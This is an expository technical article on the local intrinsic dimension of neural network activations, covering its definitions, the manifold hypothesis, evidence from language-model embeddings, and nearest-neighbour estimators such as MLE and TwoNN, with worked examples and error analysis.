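# Local Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Activations: Definition, Estimation and Use as a Measure of Representational Complexity

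## What the intrinsic dimension of activations is

The intrinsic dimension of a neural network's activations is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Each layer represents an input as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the lists produced for real images or text vary in far fewer independent directions than their length allows. Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between activations, and many interpret it as a measure of how complex the network's representation is. That interpretation is contested, partly because several different quantities have nearly the same name.

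### Activations as points

In the simplest kind of network, each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using its own weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to get one number. The outputs of all the units, in a fixed order, form the layer's activation for that input, also called its representation or hidden state. If the layer has three units, the activation is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. If it has 4,096 units, the activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where distance is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

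The points that many inputs produce in a layer form that layer's point cloud. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) passed 1,440 computer-rendered pictures, showing 40 objects from 36 viewpoints each, through VGG-16, a network that classifies images. At the network's fourth pooling layer, which summarises small patches of the image, each picture was a point with about 100,000 coordinates, and this number is the ambient dimension. The pictures differed only in object and viewpoint, and the estimated intrinsic dimension was near 19.

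For language models, researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to keep. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a separate activation for each token. In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the experiments of Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, a passage of 100 tokens produces 100 points in each of the 36 layers, and each point has 4,096 coordinates. The same word has different activations in different sentences because the activation depends on the context. Many researchers keep only the last token of each text. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, explain that the layer computes the last token's activation from all the positions up to it, so that one point carries information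 about the whole input. Their 10,000 prompts therefore become 10,000 points per layer. The main experiments in *Less is More* (2025) instead use 60,000 tokens, drawn from any position in 7,000 sequences.

### Coordinates, linear directions and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension overstates the number of independent ways activations vary, because the units of a layer all respond to the same input and their outputs are related. If one unit always outputs twice what another does, their joint outputs lie on a straight line. If it always outputs the square of what the other does, they lie on a parabola, but still only one quantity can vary freely.

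A circle in a large space makes the difference exact. Take a space with 1,000 coordinates and choose two perpendicular directions in it, u and v, each of length 1. Then place a point for every angle θ by the rule

p(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v.

The ambient dimension is 1,000, and every coordinate changes as θ goes round unless u and v happen to line up with the axes. The linear dimension is 2, because all the points lie in the plane that u and v span. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle θ, is enough to say where on the circle a point lies. Intrinsic dimension is a local idea, since a short enough piece of the circle is nearly a straight line. A step of 0.1 along a circle of radius 1, for example, departs from a straight line by only about 0.005.

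Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual tool for counting linear directions. It finds the straight direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest spread, and so on. For points spaced evenly round the circle, it returns two directions with half of the variance each and nothing in the other 998. It cannot return 1, because no straight line contains a circle. PCA's count can exceed the intrinsic dimension by much more than this. If the rule also puts cos 2θ and sin 2θ along a second pair of perpendicular directions, cos 3θ and sin 3θ along a third, and so on up to the five-hundredth, the curve has equal variance in all 1,000 directions. PCA then cannot discard any of them, although one angle still determines every point.

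Trained networks also have gaps between linear and intrinsic dimension, though milder ones. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires keeping count of characters. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages lay along one twisting curve, where position corresponds to the count. The linear dimension is therefore about 6 and the intrinsic dimension 1. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between a separate direction for every count, which would be wasteful, and a single straight line, which could not keep the counts distinct enough.

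The difference is larger for a whole layer. Ansuini and colleagues found that about 200 principal components were needed to reach 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. The same activations had an intrinsic dimension of about 18 when estimated with TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. To check whether TwoNN gives small estimates for any data, they generated Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as the activations, so that PCA would give the same result for both. The TwoNN estimate for the Gaussian data was about a hundred times larger and kept growing as they added points, while the estimate for the real activations stayed stable. The low intrinsic dimension of the real activations therefore comes from nonlinear relations between units, which PCA does not detect.

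PCA with a cut-off can also undercount dimensions. If points are spread evenly over a flat strip ten units long and one unit wide, the long direction holds 99% of the variance, so a 90% cut-off counts one dimension instead of two. The PCA count depends on how far the points spread along each direction, whereas the intrinsic dimension does not, because it is defined in ever smaller neighbourhoods, where the points spread equally in both directions.

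### The manifold hypothesis

Most of this literature assumes that the points lie on a manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives a working definition of a manifold as a smooth object inside a larger space, where d coordinates are enough to describe the surroundings of any point on the object. Its intrinsic dimension is d. The surface of a globe sits in three-dimensional space but has d = 2, since latitude and longitude locate any place on it.

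The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Almost any random way of filling in that list looks like static, so the pictures that people take must occupy a small part of the space. Schulte and Rügamer note that many researchers credit part of the success of deep learning to this low-dimensional structure, but that the hypothesis is still debated. A common variant replaces the single manifold with several disconnected ones, for instance one for each category of image, and lets each have its own dimension.

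For language models, the evidence against a single smooth manifold is more direct. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which are the fixed vectors, one per token, that a model starts with before any layer acts. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token as r grows. On a gently curved manifold without an edge, the logarithm of the count increases linearly with the logarithm of r, and the slope is the dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold at that token. All four models showed such changes, and the local dimension varied widely from token to token. The test cannot distinguish a true break in the manifold from very sharp curvature. It also covers only the input embeddings, not the hidden layers, although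 Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the irregularities persist into a model's output.

Another problem is mistaking separate clusters for a smooth shape, as with the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the activations for the seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon, and phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift an activation slightly towards the neighbouring day. This suggested a circle on which position represents time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Naming a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the weekday activations formed seven clusters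 with nothing between them. The smooth ring is thus a curve that researchers drew through the clusters. A dimension estimate from points inside the Monday cluster would measure how the activation for "Monday" varies with its context, not the dimension of the ring.

The exact definition of intrinsic dimension is the rate at which the share of points inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. This definition does not require the points to lie on a manifold, but without a manifold the dimension is not guaranteed to be a whole number or the same everywhere.

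### One number for a cloud, or one for each point

If the dimension varies across a cloud of points, a single figure for the whole cloud depends on how the local values are combined. For example, if points are scattered over a balloon and its string, the dimension is 1 near a point on the string and 2 on the balloon's skin. The Hausdorff dimension, one standard definition for the whole set, is the largest value among the pieces, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, so it is 2 even if nearly all the points lie on the string. An estimator that pools measurements from every point would instead return a value between 1 and 2, depending on how many points came from each part.

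The original TwoNN computes a ratio of distances at every point, then uses all the ratios to estimate one global value (*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, 2025). The survey classifies estimators as local or global, but notes that almost any reliable method starts from local information. *Less is More* makes TwoNN local by running it separately on the nearest neighbours of each token, with 128 neighbours in its fine-tuning experiments. The resulting values differ widely between tokens of the same layer.

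Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, prefer to estimate a dimension for each point because a single dimension for the whole cloud hides the differences between individual texts. To study sentence length with whole-cloud dimensions, for example, a researcher has to sort the texts into groups and estimate a dimension for each group, which becomes unwieldy when several properties matter at once. A whole-cloud dimension is useful as a single number to compare across layers or networks, but it depends on the choice of points as well as on the network, as Osman and colleagues show.

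### LID, LLID and two quantities that concern parameters

The per-point quantity is usually abbreviated LID, for local intrinsic dimension or dimensionality. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) is an early example of its use on the activations of deep networks. LLID is a different quantity, the last-layer intrinsic dimension, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues introduced in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022). It is a single TwoNN estimate for the cloud of last-layer activations on the validation set (data kept out of training). They proposed it as a measure of representational complexity, with low values associated with better performance on new data. They also introduced the peak intrinsic dimension, which is the largest such estimate over all layers.

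| Quantity | What receives one number |
|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension (LID) | Each point, in any layer |
| Mean LID | A layer's cloud, as the average of its per-point values |
| Last-layer intrinsic dimension (LLID) | The last layer's cloud, from one pooled estimate |
| Peak intrinsic dimension | The network, as the largest whole-cloud estimate over its layers |

LID and LLID are easy to confuse because their estimates in this literature mostly start from the same nearest-neighbour distances, and because an estimate can be both local and last-layer. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) applies TwoNN to the 100 nearest neighbours of each word in a story, using last-layer activations. This gives a last-layer LID for each word, not an LLID. *Less is More* also works mainly with the last layer, but averages the per-token values into one number.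 That number describes the same cloud as LLID but is calculated differently. The word "local" is also used loosely. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "local intrinsic dimension" for one number per layer, calculated by pooling the distances from each activation to its 20 nearest neighbours. Here "local" refers to the distances used in the estimate, which describes the whole cloud.

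Two more quantities have similar names but describe a network's parameters, not its activations. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced the intrinsic dimension of a parameter space in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. It is the smallest number of random directions in that space along which training can still reach a good solution, about 750 for a digit classifier with 199,210 parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the local learning coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It is an exponent that describes how fast the volume of almost equally good parameter settings around a trained network shrinks as the allowed extra error goes to zero.

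## Local intrinsic dimension at a single point

The exact definition of local intrinsic dimension comes from how the volume of a ball grows with its radius. The ball of radius r around a point contains everything within distance r of it. Doubling r doubles the length inside the ball on a line, quadruples the area in a plane and multiplies the volume by eight in three-dimensional space. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, so d is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, describes how to apply this to data by counting points instead of measuring volume. If 10 activations lie within distance r of a chosen one and 80 lie within distance 2r, the ratio is 8 and the dimension is 3, even if each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

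The radii can differ by any factor. If N₁ points lie within r₁ and N₂ points within r₂, then

d = (log N₂ − log N₁) / (log r₂ − log r₁),

which is a slope on a graph of log count against log radius. In real data this slope changes with the radii. The mathematical definition removes the choice of radii by letting them shrink to zero.

### The pointwise dimension

Let μ be the probability distribution that the points come from, and let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a new point lands within distance r of x. If this probability equals c · r^d for small r, with some constant c, then taking logarithms and dividing by log r gives

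log μ(B(x, r)) / log r = d + log c / log r.

As r goes to zero, log r goes to minus infinity and the last term disappears. The pointwise dimension at x is therefore

d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r.

Schulte and Rügamer note that Lai-Sang Young introduced this quantity in 1982. If the ratio does not converge, the point has different upper and lower pointwise dimensions instead of a single one.

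The constant c makes this ratio a poor estimate of the dimension at any particular radius. For points that fill a unit square evenly, c is π and the limit is 2. At a point well inside the square, the ratio is 1.75 when r is 0.01, and still only 1.92 when r is one millionth. The slope between two radii avoids this problem because c cancels.

### Houle's form

Houle's definition uses that slope. Let F(r) be the probability that the distance from x to a random point is at most r. This is the same number as μ(B(x, r)), now treated as a function of the radius. For two radii that differ by a factor of 1 + ε, the slope becomes, as ε goes to zero,

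lim (ε → 0) [log F((1 + ε)r) − log F(r)] / log(1 + ε) = r F′(r) / F(r).

The right-hand side follows from the chain rule. A small step dr changes log F by F′(r)/F(r) · dr and changes log r by dr/r, and the slope is the first change divided by the second. The local intrinsic dimension at x is the limit of this slope as the radius shrinks:

LID(x) = lim (r → 0) r F′(r) / F(r).

The expression r F′(r)/F(r) is roughly the percentage by which the probability inside the ball grows when the radius grows by one per cent. If F(r) is proportional to r^20, a radius one per cent larger takes in about 22% more points. Houle, who was studying search in large databases, also called this expression the indiscriminability of the distance, because a search that overshoots slightly can return an unmanageable number of objects. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses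 the equality of local intrinsic dimension and indiscriminability as a reason to select features for which both are low, because noise then disturbs the ranking of neighbours less.

The two definitions agree when the points have a smooth density. Suppose that the points near x lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and that their density κ is continuous and positive at x. A small enough piece of the surface is almost flat and its density almost constant, so

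F(r) ≈ κ(x) · ω_d · r^d,

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The pointwise formula gives d, with κ(x) · ω_d in the role of c. In Houle's formula, F′(r) is approximately d · κ(x) · ω_d · r^(d−1), so r F′(r)/F(r) tends to d and everything else cancels. For points spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, the slope is 1.10 at r = 1 and 1.0008 at r = 0.1, and the limit is exactly 1.

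The agreement goes beyond smooth surfaces. By L'Hôpital's rule, whenever Houle's limit exists, the pointwise dimension also exists and has the same value. *Local dimension and recurrent circulation patterns in long-term climate simulations* (Buschow and Friederichs, 2018) proves the match differently, using a theorem of Houle's that *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) also relies on. By this theorem, the ratio of the probabilities in two small balls approaches the ratio of their radii raised to the power LID(x). Halving a very small radius therefore divides the probability by 2^d, the rule that the definition started from.

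The condition that the density is positive matters because LID depends on how the points are distributed as well as on the shape they form. If points fill a plane with a density that is proportional to the distance from x, and so is zero at x, then F(r) grows as r³ and the LID at x is 3, although the plane has dimension 2. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), an early application to deep networks, accordingly calls the value only a rough indication of the dimension of the surface that best fits the data near x.

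### Hard cases

The most common difficulty is a line with slight noise. Robinson and colleagues illustrate it with a long, narrow strip in a plane. If the strip is 0.1 wide and x lies on its centre line, a ball of radius up to 0.05 fits inside it, so the probability grows as r² and the slope is 2. The slope falls to 1.09 at r = 0.1 and 1.003 at r = 0.5. If the noise points in every direction of a space with 1,000 coordinates, the slope at the smallest radii is 1,000, and so is the limit. This holds however faint the noise is, although most people would call the shape a line.

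If data lie on a line and a plane that cross, the dimension depends on the point. Suppose the line meets the plane at a right angle, and the probability per unit length on the line equals the probability per unit area on the plane. Points on the line have dimension 1, and the other points on the plane have dimension 2. At the crossing, F(r) is proportional to 2r + πr². The 2r term dominates at small radii, so the dimension there is 1.

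For a point on the plane near the crossing, 0.1 away from the line, the slope is 2 until the ball reaches the line. It jumps to 4.7 at r = 0.11, because a small increase in the radius brings in many points from the line. It then falls to 1.5 at r = 0.2 and climbs slowly back towards 2 at large radii. The slope at a finite radius can therefore exceed the ambient dimension, which is 3 here.

A finite set of points has dimension 0 everywhere. Once r is smaller than the distance to the nearest other point, the ball contains only x, and its probability stays at 1/n for n equally likely points. Since log(1/n) is constant, dividing it by log r gives 0 in the limit. Houle points out that classical measures such as the Hausdorff dimension are also zero for any finite set, which makes them impractical to apply directly to data. We can instead treat the data as a sample from a continuous distribution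 and let the dimension describe that distribution. This step is open to question for language models, since Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension of the models' activations is zero.

Fractals can have a local intrinsic dimension that is not a whole number. Suppose we delete the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, always dividing the probability equally between the pieces. A radius of 1 around the left end contains all the probability, a radius of 1/3 contains half, and a radius of 1/9 contains a quarter. Tripling the radius doubles the probability, so 3^d = 2 and d is about 0.63. Houle's formula does not apply because it requires a distance distribution with a density. Here F is constant across every gap, so r F′(r)/F(r) is 0 at almost every radius. The counting formula still gives 0.63 if the two radii differ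 by a factor of 3.

### Dimension at scale r

Both definitions are limits, but in practice dimension is measured at some radius r. The useful quantity is therefore the slope before the limit, r F′(r)/F(r), or its version for two radii some way apart, which is called the dimension at scale r. Papers on neural networks usually state Houle's definition in two steps, first the value at distance r and then the limit. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Unsupervised Embedding Adaptation via Early-Stage Feature Reconstruction for Few-Shot Classification*, do so for the features of an image classifier, then compute the value from each point's 20 nearest neighbours. This approximates the value at distance r, with r set by how far away those neighbours are.

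More data shrinks the radius, but very slowly when the dimension is high. With n points, the nearest neighbour of x lies roughly at the distance r where n · F(r) = 1, so this distance is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d). Halving it takes four times as many points in two dimensions, but 2^20 times as many, or about a million, in 20 dimensions.

Buschow and Friederichs ran into this limit with a simplified model of the atmosphere. They simulated 1,000 years of winter weather and treated each day's sea-level pressure at 782 North Atlantic grid points as a single point in 782-dimensional space. For 10,000 of these days, they estimated the local dimension from the closest 1% of the other days, then gradually narrowed this to the closest 0.1%. The average estimate rose throughout, with no sign of slowing. Other researchers' results suggest that the full model's dimension is around 100, and reaching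 that value with this method would require simulating on the order of millions of years.

Even so, days with an unusually low estimated local dimension tended to have low pressure south of Greenland and high pressure near the Azores, and the pattern held at slightly different thresholds. A dimension at a fixed scale can therefore rank points usefully even when it is far from the limit. Comparing values from different scales is riskier, since the noisy strip has dimension 2 or 1 depending only on the radius.

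### One manifold or several

If all the points of a cloud lay on one connected manifold, the dimension would be the same everywhere and a local definition would add little. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the data lie on several disconnected manifolds instead. In its example of handwritten digits, a 2 can change smoothly into any other 2, but on the way to an 8 it passes through shapes that are neither. An 8 also probably takes more numbers to describe than a 1.

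To test for disconnected pieces, they used image generators that turn random numbers into pictures through a continuous function. They prove that such a generator can produce only a connected set, so if the real images form disconnected pieces, it must also produce images that lie between them. They trained one generator on all the classes of a data set and then, with the same total computation, one generator per class. Using one generator per class improved a standard image-quality score, for which lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 51.2 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

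Splitting the images at random instead of by class made the score worse on all three, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the difference was within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting by class made the score worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images. Splitting CIFAR-100 into ten clusters found by an algorithm improved the score from 145.0 to 134.3. They regard disconnected data as the simplest explanation, but the experiment does not rule out that a single class is easier to model than a mixture even if thin bridges connect the classes.

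Brown and colleagues give more direct evidence for different dimensions. They estimated the dimension of each class separately and found that it varied widely between classes in ImageNet and every other data set they tried except SVHN. The pattern was mostly the same for different neighbourhood sizes, and subsampling showed that it was not due to chance.

They also built a test case whose dimension was partly known. They generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with a network that takes 120 numbers as input, and another 64,000 with all but one of those numbers set to zero. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set, 3 for the second, and 5 for the two combined, which describes neither set. The estimator averages the reciprocals of the local dimensions, so low-dimensional points pull the result down. The harmonic mean of 22 and 3, which is computed the same way, is 5.3.

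These experiments concern pixels, and activations need not have the same structure. A network's layers are normally continuous functions, which can merge separate pieces but cannot split a connected one. Activations do contain separate pieces, though, such as the seven weekday clusters in Llama-3.1-8B, which have nothing between them.

The pointwise dimension applies unchanged to such a cloud. If x lies on one piece and the other pieces are some distance away, every ball around x with a radius smaller than that distance contains points only from x's own piece, so the limit is the dimension of that piece. A single figure for the whole cloud, such as the 5 above, has to combine the pieces.

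A measured local dimension has this advantage only if the neighbourhood is smaller than the gap. When a piece holds 30 points and the estimator uses 100 neighbours, most of the neighbours lie outside that piece. Brown and colleagues also note that their hypothesis does not cover a dimension that varies within one connected piece, as happens where the line crosses the plane, but the pointwise definition covers this case.

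### Token embeddings at two scales

Robinson and colleagues' evidence from language models' input embeddings is harder to reconcile with any collection of smooth pieces, because it concerns the area around individual tokens. The slope of their graph of log count against log radius at radius r is the dimension at that scale. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the graph is nearly straight, with a slope of about 53. For many other tokens, the slope is much steeper at small radii than at larger ones. The medians over all tokens in each model show the size of this difference.

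| Model | Coordinates per embedding | Median dimension at smaller radii | Median dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 108 | 5 |

The noisy strip produces a drop of this kind. Robinson and colleagues therefore tested a second, more permissive hypothesis, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. Under this hypothesis, each point on a smooth, low-dimensional base has a small spread in further directions, which may be noise. The slope can then fall as the radius grows, but it can never rise. A significant rise is evidence against the fibre bundle, and such a rise also occurs next to a plane when the ball reaches a line.

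Robinson and colleagues found such rises at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral-7B, one in Llemma-7B and none in Pythia-6.9B. Some are words with more than one role, such as "affect" and "monitor", and others are fragments such as "aunder", which can be part of "launder". They suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities, but there are too few tokens to establish this.

At a threshold of p < 0.001, the test rejects the plain manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of the other models. Chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 if the p-values were not corrected for multiple testing, but Robinson and colleagues state that they account for it. Even without that correction, the smallest p-value in each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, is too small to be due to chance among 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. The evidence against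 a manifold is therefore strong for a few tokens in each model and weaker for most of the others where the test rejects the hypothesis.

The spread of dimensions is the broader evidence against a single manifold, although one of the figures looks doubtful. In Llemma-7B, the estimate at smaller radii is 4,096, the full number of coordinates, for at least half of the tokens. This is more likely a ceiling on the estimate than a real count of directions. The local dimension of a typical GPT-2 token also depends on the radius chosen, since the table gives medians of both 389 and 14 for the same embeddings.

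## Estimating dimension from distances to nearest neighbours

Both definitions of local dimension use the probability that a random point falls inside a small ball. Researchers don't know this probability for real activations, so they estimate dimension from the distances between sampled points. These distances depend on dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge. Along a line, a point's nearest neighbours are spread over all distances up to the farthest of them, whereas in 100 dimensions nearly all are almost as far away as the farthest. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), TwoNN and GRIDE, the usual choices in work on neural networks, all estimate dimension from how strongly the neighbours concentrate near the edge.

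### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Let T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ T_k be the distances from a point x to its k nearest neighbours. The derivation assumes that the data inside the ball of radius T_k around x lie on a flat d-dimensional surface with constant density. Given T_k, each of the k − 1 neighbours inside the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so each of them lies within distance t of x with probability (t/T_k)^d.

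The next step replaces an inner neighbour's distance T with its log ratio, s = log(T_k/T), using natural logarithms. The log ratio is 0 at the edge of the ball and grows as the neighbour gets closer to x. It exceeds a value c exactly when T is less than T_k · e^(−c), so

P(s > c) = (e^(−c))^d = e^(−dc).

This is an exponential distribution with rate d, and its mean is 1/d. In ten dimensions, for example, the log ratios average 0.1, and a typical inner neighbour is about 90% as far away as the k-th. To estimate d, we average the k − 1 log ratios and take the inverse:

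d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

The estimator is called the maximum likelihood estimator because this value of d makes the observed distances most probable. Each log ratio s has probability density d · e^(−ds), so the logarithm of their joint density is (k − 1) log d − dS, where S is the sum of the log ratios. This expression peaks where its slope in d, (k − 1)/d − S, is zero, which gives d = (k − 1)/S again.

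Suppose that the five nearest neighbours of a point lie at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives 0.470, 0.288, 0.134 and 0.065. The mean is 0.239, and the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, about 4.2. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, because the formula uses only their ratios. Layers whose activations differ in scale therefore need no rescaling before their estimates are compared.

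*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) introduced the estimator with a different derivation. It treats the points reached by a ball growing outwards from x as arrivals in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently of one another. The arrival rate at radius t is κ · ω_d · d · t^(d−1), which is the density times the surface area of the ball. Fitting κ and d together to the observed arrivals gives the same formula for d, which does not contain κ. The same estimator therefore works in crowded and sparse regions of the cloud, as long as the density is constant within each ball.

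The density does not have to be constant within the ball. If it rises evenly from one side to the other, the extra points on the dense side make up for the missing ones on the sparse side, and the expected number within radius r still grows as r^d. The derivation does not need a manifold either, because Houle's theorem shows that, in small balls, the starting formula (t/T_k)^d still holds approximately with LID(x) in place of d. In *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Nett and colleagues (2015) used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually small or large values, to derive several estimators of LID(x), including a maximum-likelihood estimator.

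### The random error at a single point

The formula divides by a random sum, which makes the estimate too high on average. The sum S of k − 1 exponential variables follows a gamma distribution, so the average of 1/S is d/(k − 2) rather than d/(k − 1). Levina and Bickel note that using (k − 2)/S as the estimate removes this bias. In the example, the correction lowers the estimate by 25%, from 4.19 to 3/0.956 = 3.14. The reduction is 5% at k = 20 and 1% at k = 100.

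The same distribution gives the random error. The average of 1/S² is d²/((k − 2)(k − 3)), so the square of the corrected estimate averages d²(k − 2)/(k − 3). Subtracting d² leaves the variance:

variance = d²/(k − 3), so relative standard error = 1/√(k − 3).

This error is 71% with five neighbours, 38% with 10, 24% with 20 and 10% with 100. For the five distances above, a 95% confidence interval for the dimension is 1.1 to 9.2. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 10, 95% of the corrected estimates fall between 6.3 and 15.7.

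The formula does not include the total number of points. Collecting ten times as much data shrinks the ball around x, so the assumptions hold better, but an estimate from the same number of neighbours is just as noisy. Reducing the relative error to 5% takes 403 neighbours, and these fill a wider ball, where the assumptions hold less well.

The random error limits what we can conclude about individual tokens or images. Suppose two points both have a true dimension of 10, and we estimate each from its own 20 neighbours. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so estimates of 8 and 12 are little evidence that two points differ in dimension. Each estimate that Lee and Chung compute from 20 neighbours has this random error, although averaging over many images removes most of it.

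*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* describes an estimator called TLE, which is designed to get more information from a small neighbourhood by using the distances among the neighbours as well as their distances from x. Twenty neighbours have 190 distances among them, but these are not independent, so they add less information than 190 independent distances would. TLE also assumes that the dimension changes little between x and its neighbours.

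### Combining the estimates of many points

If every point of a cloud has the same dimension, all n(k − 1) log ratios from its n points come from the same exponential distribution, and the best estimate of the dimension is the inverse of their mean. Each point's estimate is the inverse of the mean of its own log ratios, so the combined estimate is the harmonic mean of the point estimates. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani made this argument in a 2005 comment on Levina and Bickel, who had used the ordinary average. For two points with estimates of 5 and 20, the harmonic mean is 8 and the ordinary average is 12.5.

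The harmonic mean gives high estimates less weight than the arithmetic mean does, which is appropriate if the points share one dimension. An estimate can be too high by any amount when a few neighbours happen to lie close to the edge of the ball, but it can never fall below zero.

Each uncorrected estimate is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) on average, and taking the ordinary average over more points does not remove this bias. It is largest at small k, and at k = 3 it doubles the estimate. In Levina and Bickel's tests with Gaussian data, estimates were far too high at the smallest k, which this bias alone could produce. They avoided such small values by averaging the results for k from 10 to 20, where the factor is still about 1.08. This may explain why they obtained 2.1 instead of 2 on 1,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space.

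Dividing by k − 2 removes this excess from the ordinary average but leaves it noisier than the harmonic mean. If the points' estimates are independent, the corrected ordinary average has variance d²/(n(k − 3)), and the harmonic mean, after a similar small correction, has variance d²/(n(k − 1) − 2). With five neighbours per point, the ordinary average's variance is about twice the harmonic mean's, but with 20 it is only about 12% larger.

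Estimates at nearby points are not fully independent because the points share neighbours. Levina and Bickel argue that n points with k neighbours each form roughly n/k independent groups, so the variance of the combined estimate should fall in proportion to 1/n. In their simulations, the standard deviation calculated by assuming independence was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual one. For 10,000 points with 20 neighbours each, the independence formula gives a relative error of about 0.2%. Random error is therefore small for a whole cloud, but the systematic errors from noise, curvature and small samples do not average out.

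The argument for the harmonic mean fails if the dimension differs between points, as it did in the mixed set of golden retriever pictures. If half of a layer's activations have dimension 5 and half have dimension 20, one paper could report the harmonic mean, 8, and another the arithmetic mean, 12.5. Schulte and Rügamer describe the harmonic mean as the usual choice, whereas Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, list both averages in their comparison of 28 language models. Their printed formula for the point estimate leaves out the final inverse, so it would give 0.24 instead of 4.19.

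Tests on real pictures are harder to judge because the true dimension is less certain. Levina and Bickel estimated 3.1 for 481 video frames of a rotating hand, although the hand moved along a one-dimensional path. They estimated 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face in which the lighting and two angles of the head varied. They considered both results reasonable because several basis images, such as front, back and profile, are needed to represent the poses. But the number of basis images is a linear dimension, and a smooth motion with one parameter has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many basis images it needs. The extra dimensions more likely come from noise, or from sharp bends in the curve between frames.

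### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the neighbourhood to the two nearest neighbours, so that the density has to be constant only as far as T₂. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses the ratio T₂/T₁ at every point. Given T₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so it lies within T₂/q with probability q^(−d). Therefore

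P(T₂/T₁ > q) = q^(−d), for q ≥ 1.

In a region of constant density, the ratio of a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours follows a Pareto distribution whose exponent is the intrinsic dimension d. Facco and colleagues derive this from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. Each volume follows an exponential distribution whose rate is the density, and the density cancels when one volume is divided by another.

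At a single point, the estimate from two neighbours would be 1/log(T₂/T₁), which is the MLE with k = 2 and has an infinite average. TwoNN therefore pools the ratios q₁, …, q_n from all n points. Their logarithms follow an exponential distribution with rate d, so the earlier reasoning gives the likelihood formula

d̂ = (n − 1) / Σ log q_i.

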